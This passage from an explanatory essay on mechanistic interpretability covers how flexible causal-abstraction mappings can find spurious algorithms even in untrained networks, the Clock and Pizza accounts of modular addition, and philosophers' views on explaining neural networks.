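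This happens because, if every input has its own state, a complicated enough mapping can recover the input from the state. It can then calculate what the algorithm would answer after the swap and produce a state that makes the rest of the network give that answer. For example, if a layer holds 4, 5 and 7 without having added any of them, a mapping that does the addition itself could still seem to show that the layer contains a + b.

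Straight directions, like the one in the two-unit example, don't have this freedom. Sutter and colleagues compared them with flexible, curved mappings in a small network that did the task with two pairs. With straight directions, accuracy fell sharply in the third layer, which suggested that the separate comparisons were no longer available there. With curved mappings, accuracy was almost perfect in every layer. So a conclusion about where the network makes its comparisons would depend on the type of mapping.

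Curved mappings also reached over 80% accuracy in untrained networks with random weights. The team then tried the mappings on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, using the task of choosing the right name at the end of a sentence, as in the example about Ann and Tom. The mappings achieved perfect alignment with untrained models of every size, and some alignment with the two smallest trained models, which never learned the task.

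The main limit of the theorem, as Sutter and colleagues acknowledge, is that it guarantees a suitable mapping exists, but not that anyone can learn it from a limited number of examples or that it will work on new ones. Accuracy was low when the test sentences contained different names from the sentences used to find the mapping. An algorithm that picks out the right name should work for any names, so this failure suggests that the mapping had learned facts about particular names. In other tests the mappings did work on new examples, so success on held-out sentences isn't enough evidence if they too closely resemble those used to find the mapping.

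Philosophers encountered a similar problem decades ago. One early proposal was that a physical system carries out a computation if its states can be mapped to the computation's states so that they occur in the right order. Critics replied that this condition is trivially easy to satisfy. David Chalmers then proposed that the system's parts must also have the right causal relations to one another. Geiger and colleagues develop this idea with causal abstraction, but accept that it leaves open which mappings to allow. They argue that generalisation and prediction are the best way to approach that question, and the test with new names is a good example of why.

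A simpler remedy is to allow only linear mappings, but these would miss anything the network represents in a more complicated way, as networks seem to do for some things. Linear mappings can also produce false positives. Sutter and colleagues found that the accuracy of linear mappings was sometimes higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that the mappings had learned some of the task. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear mappings can combine causally unrelated features so that together they imitate the variable in the researcher's algorithm. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

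Before claiming that a network switches algorithms, a researcher can run the same search on an untrained copy of the network. If an algorithm scores 95% on the trained network and 90% on the untrained one, most of the score comes from the search. The researcher can also use the same type of mapping in both contexts, since a more flexible mapping in the second could create or hide a difference. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency*, recommend tests of reasoning that combine changes that shouldn't matter with changes that should. They apply these tests to behaviour and acknowledge that the tests don't identify a system's whole internal mechanism, but the same combination would be useful for checking a mapping. For example, changing the names should leave the mapping's accuracy unchanged, while exchanging the giver and the receiver should reverse the predicted answer.

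### Adding on a clock face

Researchers who agree on what a network does can still disagree about how many algorithms it runs. The best-known case is **modular addition**, which works like adding hours on a clock. Nine o'clock plus five hours is two o'clock, because the count starts again after 12. Small networks can learn this for a clock with any number of hours. They often place the numbers around circles, so that each number *a* has an angle θ<sub>a</sub>.

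In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) described two ways such networks then find the sum. In the Clock algorithm, which earlier researchers had discovered, the network multiplies coordinates to add the two angles. In the Pizza algorithm, it takes the point halfway between the two numbers and uses that point's direction from the centre. On an ordinary clock, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. The halfway point is at 210°, and doubling this gives 420°, the same as 60°, or two o'clock.

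The difference shows up in the score that each algorithm gives to a possible answer c. For a single circle, the scores are proportional to:

Clock: cos(θ<sub>a</sub> + θ<sub>b</sub> − θ<sub>c</sub>)

Pizza: |cos((θ<sub>a</sub> − θ<sub>b</sub>) / 2)| × cos(θ<sub>a</sub> + θ<sub>b</sub> − θ<sub>c</sub>)

The extra factor in the second formula is the halfway point's distance from the centre. It is 1 for 7 + 7, about 0.87 for 6 + 8 and 0.5 for 5 + 9, although all three sums come to two o'clock. For 3 + 9 it is 0, because the halfway point is the centre, which has no direction. Networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that two numbers opposite each other on one circle are closer together on another. Small changes in a network's design or starting weights could change which algorithm it learned, and some networks ran more than one in parallel.

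McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that these are versions of a single abstract algorithm. They call it the approximate Chinese remainder theorem, after an old result about identifying a number from its remainders. For example, to add 9 and 5 on a 12-hour clock, one can use their remainders when divided by 3 and by 4. These are 0 and 1 for 9, and 2 and 1 for 5. Adding the remainders for each divisor gives 2 and 2, and the only hour with both is two o'clock. On their account, each group of neurons narrows down the answer in roughly this way, and the network combines their results.

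The two accounts are compatible because they describe the network at different levels of detail. Multiplying coordinates and averaging points are different operations, but both are ways for one circle to contribute a partial answer. The level of detail also determines which predictions are possible. Predicting which sums will give a network trouble requires knowing whether it averages points. McCracken and colleagues instead predict that the number of features a deep network needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of hours. If so, going from 100 hours to 10,000 would roughly double the number of features needed. They confirmed this in experiments, which is a better argument for their description than the fact that it covers every case, since a very vague description could do that too.

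Neither the Clock nor the Pizza necessarily applies to large language models. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) finds that Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts. To find the month six months after August, the model would add 8 and 6 to get 14, then convert 14 to February. This differs from both accounts even when the algorithms are described fairly coarsely, because the intermediate value, 14, isn't on the clock. Swapping that value between two questions would directly test whether the model uses it.

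### What philosophers of science recommend

In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, the philosophers of science Kästner and Crook (2024) object to a divide-and-conquer approach that explains pieces of a system separately without showing how it works as a whole. They recommend the coordinated strategies that biologists use to discover how a system's parts are organised. For the three retrieval mechanisms, this would mean studying how they influence one another as well as demonstrating each one.

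In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams and colleagues (2025) argue that philosophers should be ongoing partners in this research, helping to clarify its concepts and refine its methods. One open problem they discuss is how to divide a network into parts. This matters for counting algorithms because the pair B<sub>1</sub> and B<sub>2</sub> divides the same network differently from the pair D<sub>1</sub> and D<sub>2</sub>.

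Philosophers have long argued that even unlimited recordings and interventions would not by themselves explain how a brain thinks. Geiger and colleagues point out that researchers already have nearly that much access to artificial networks, limited mainly by computing power, and still disagree about which algorithms the networks run. They conclude that better instruments alone would not settle the same question about brains. Neuroscientists would also have to say which mappings they accept and how much detail they want.
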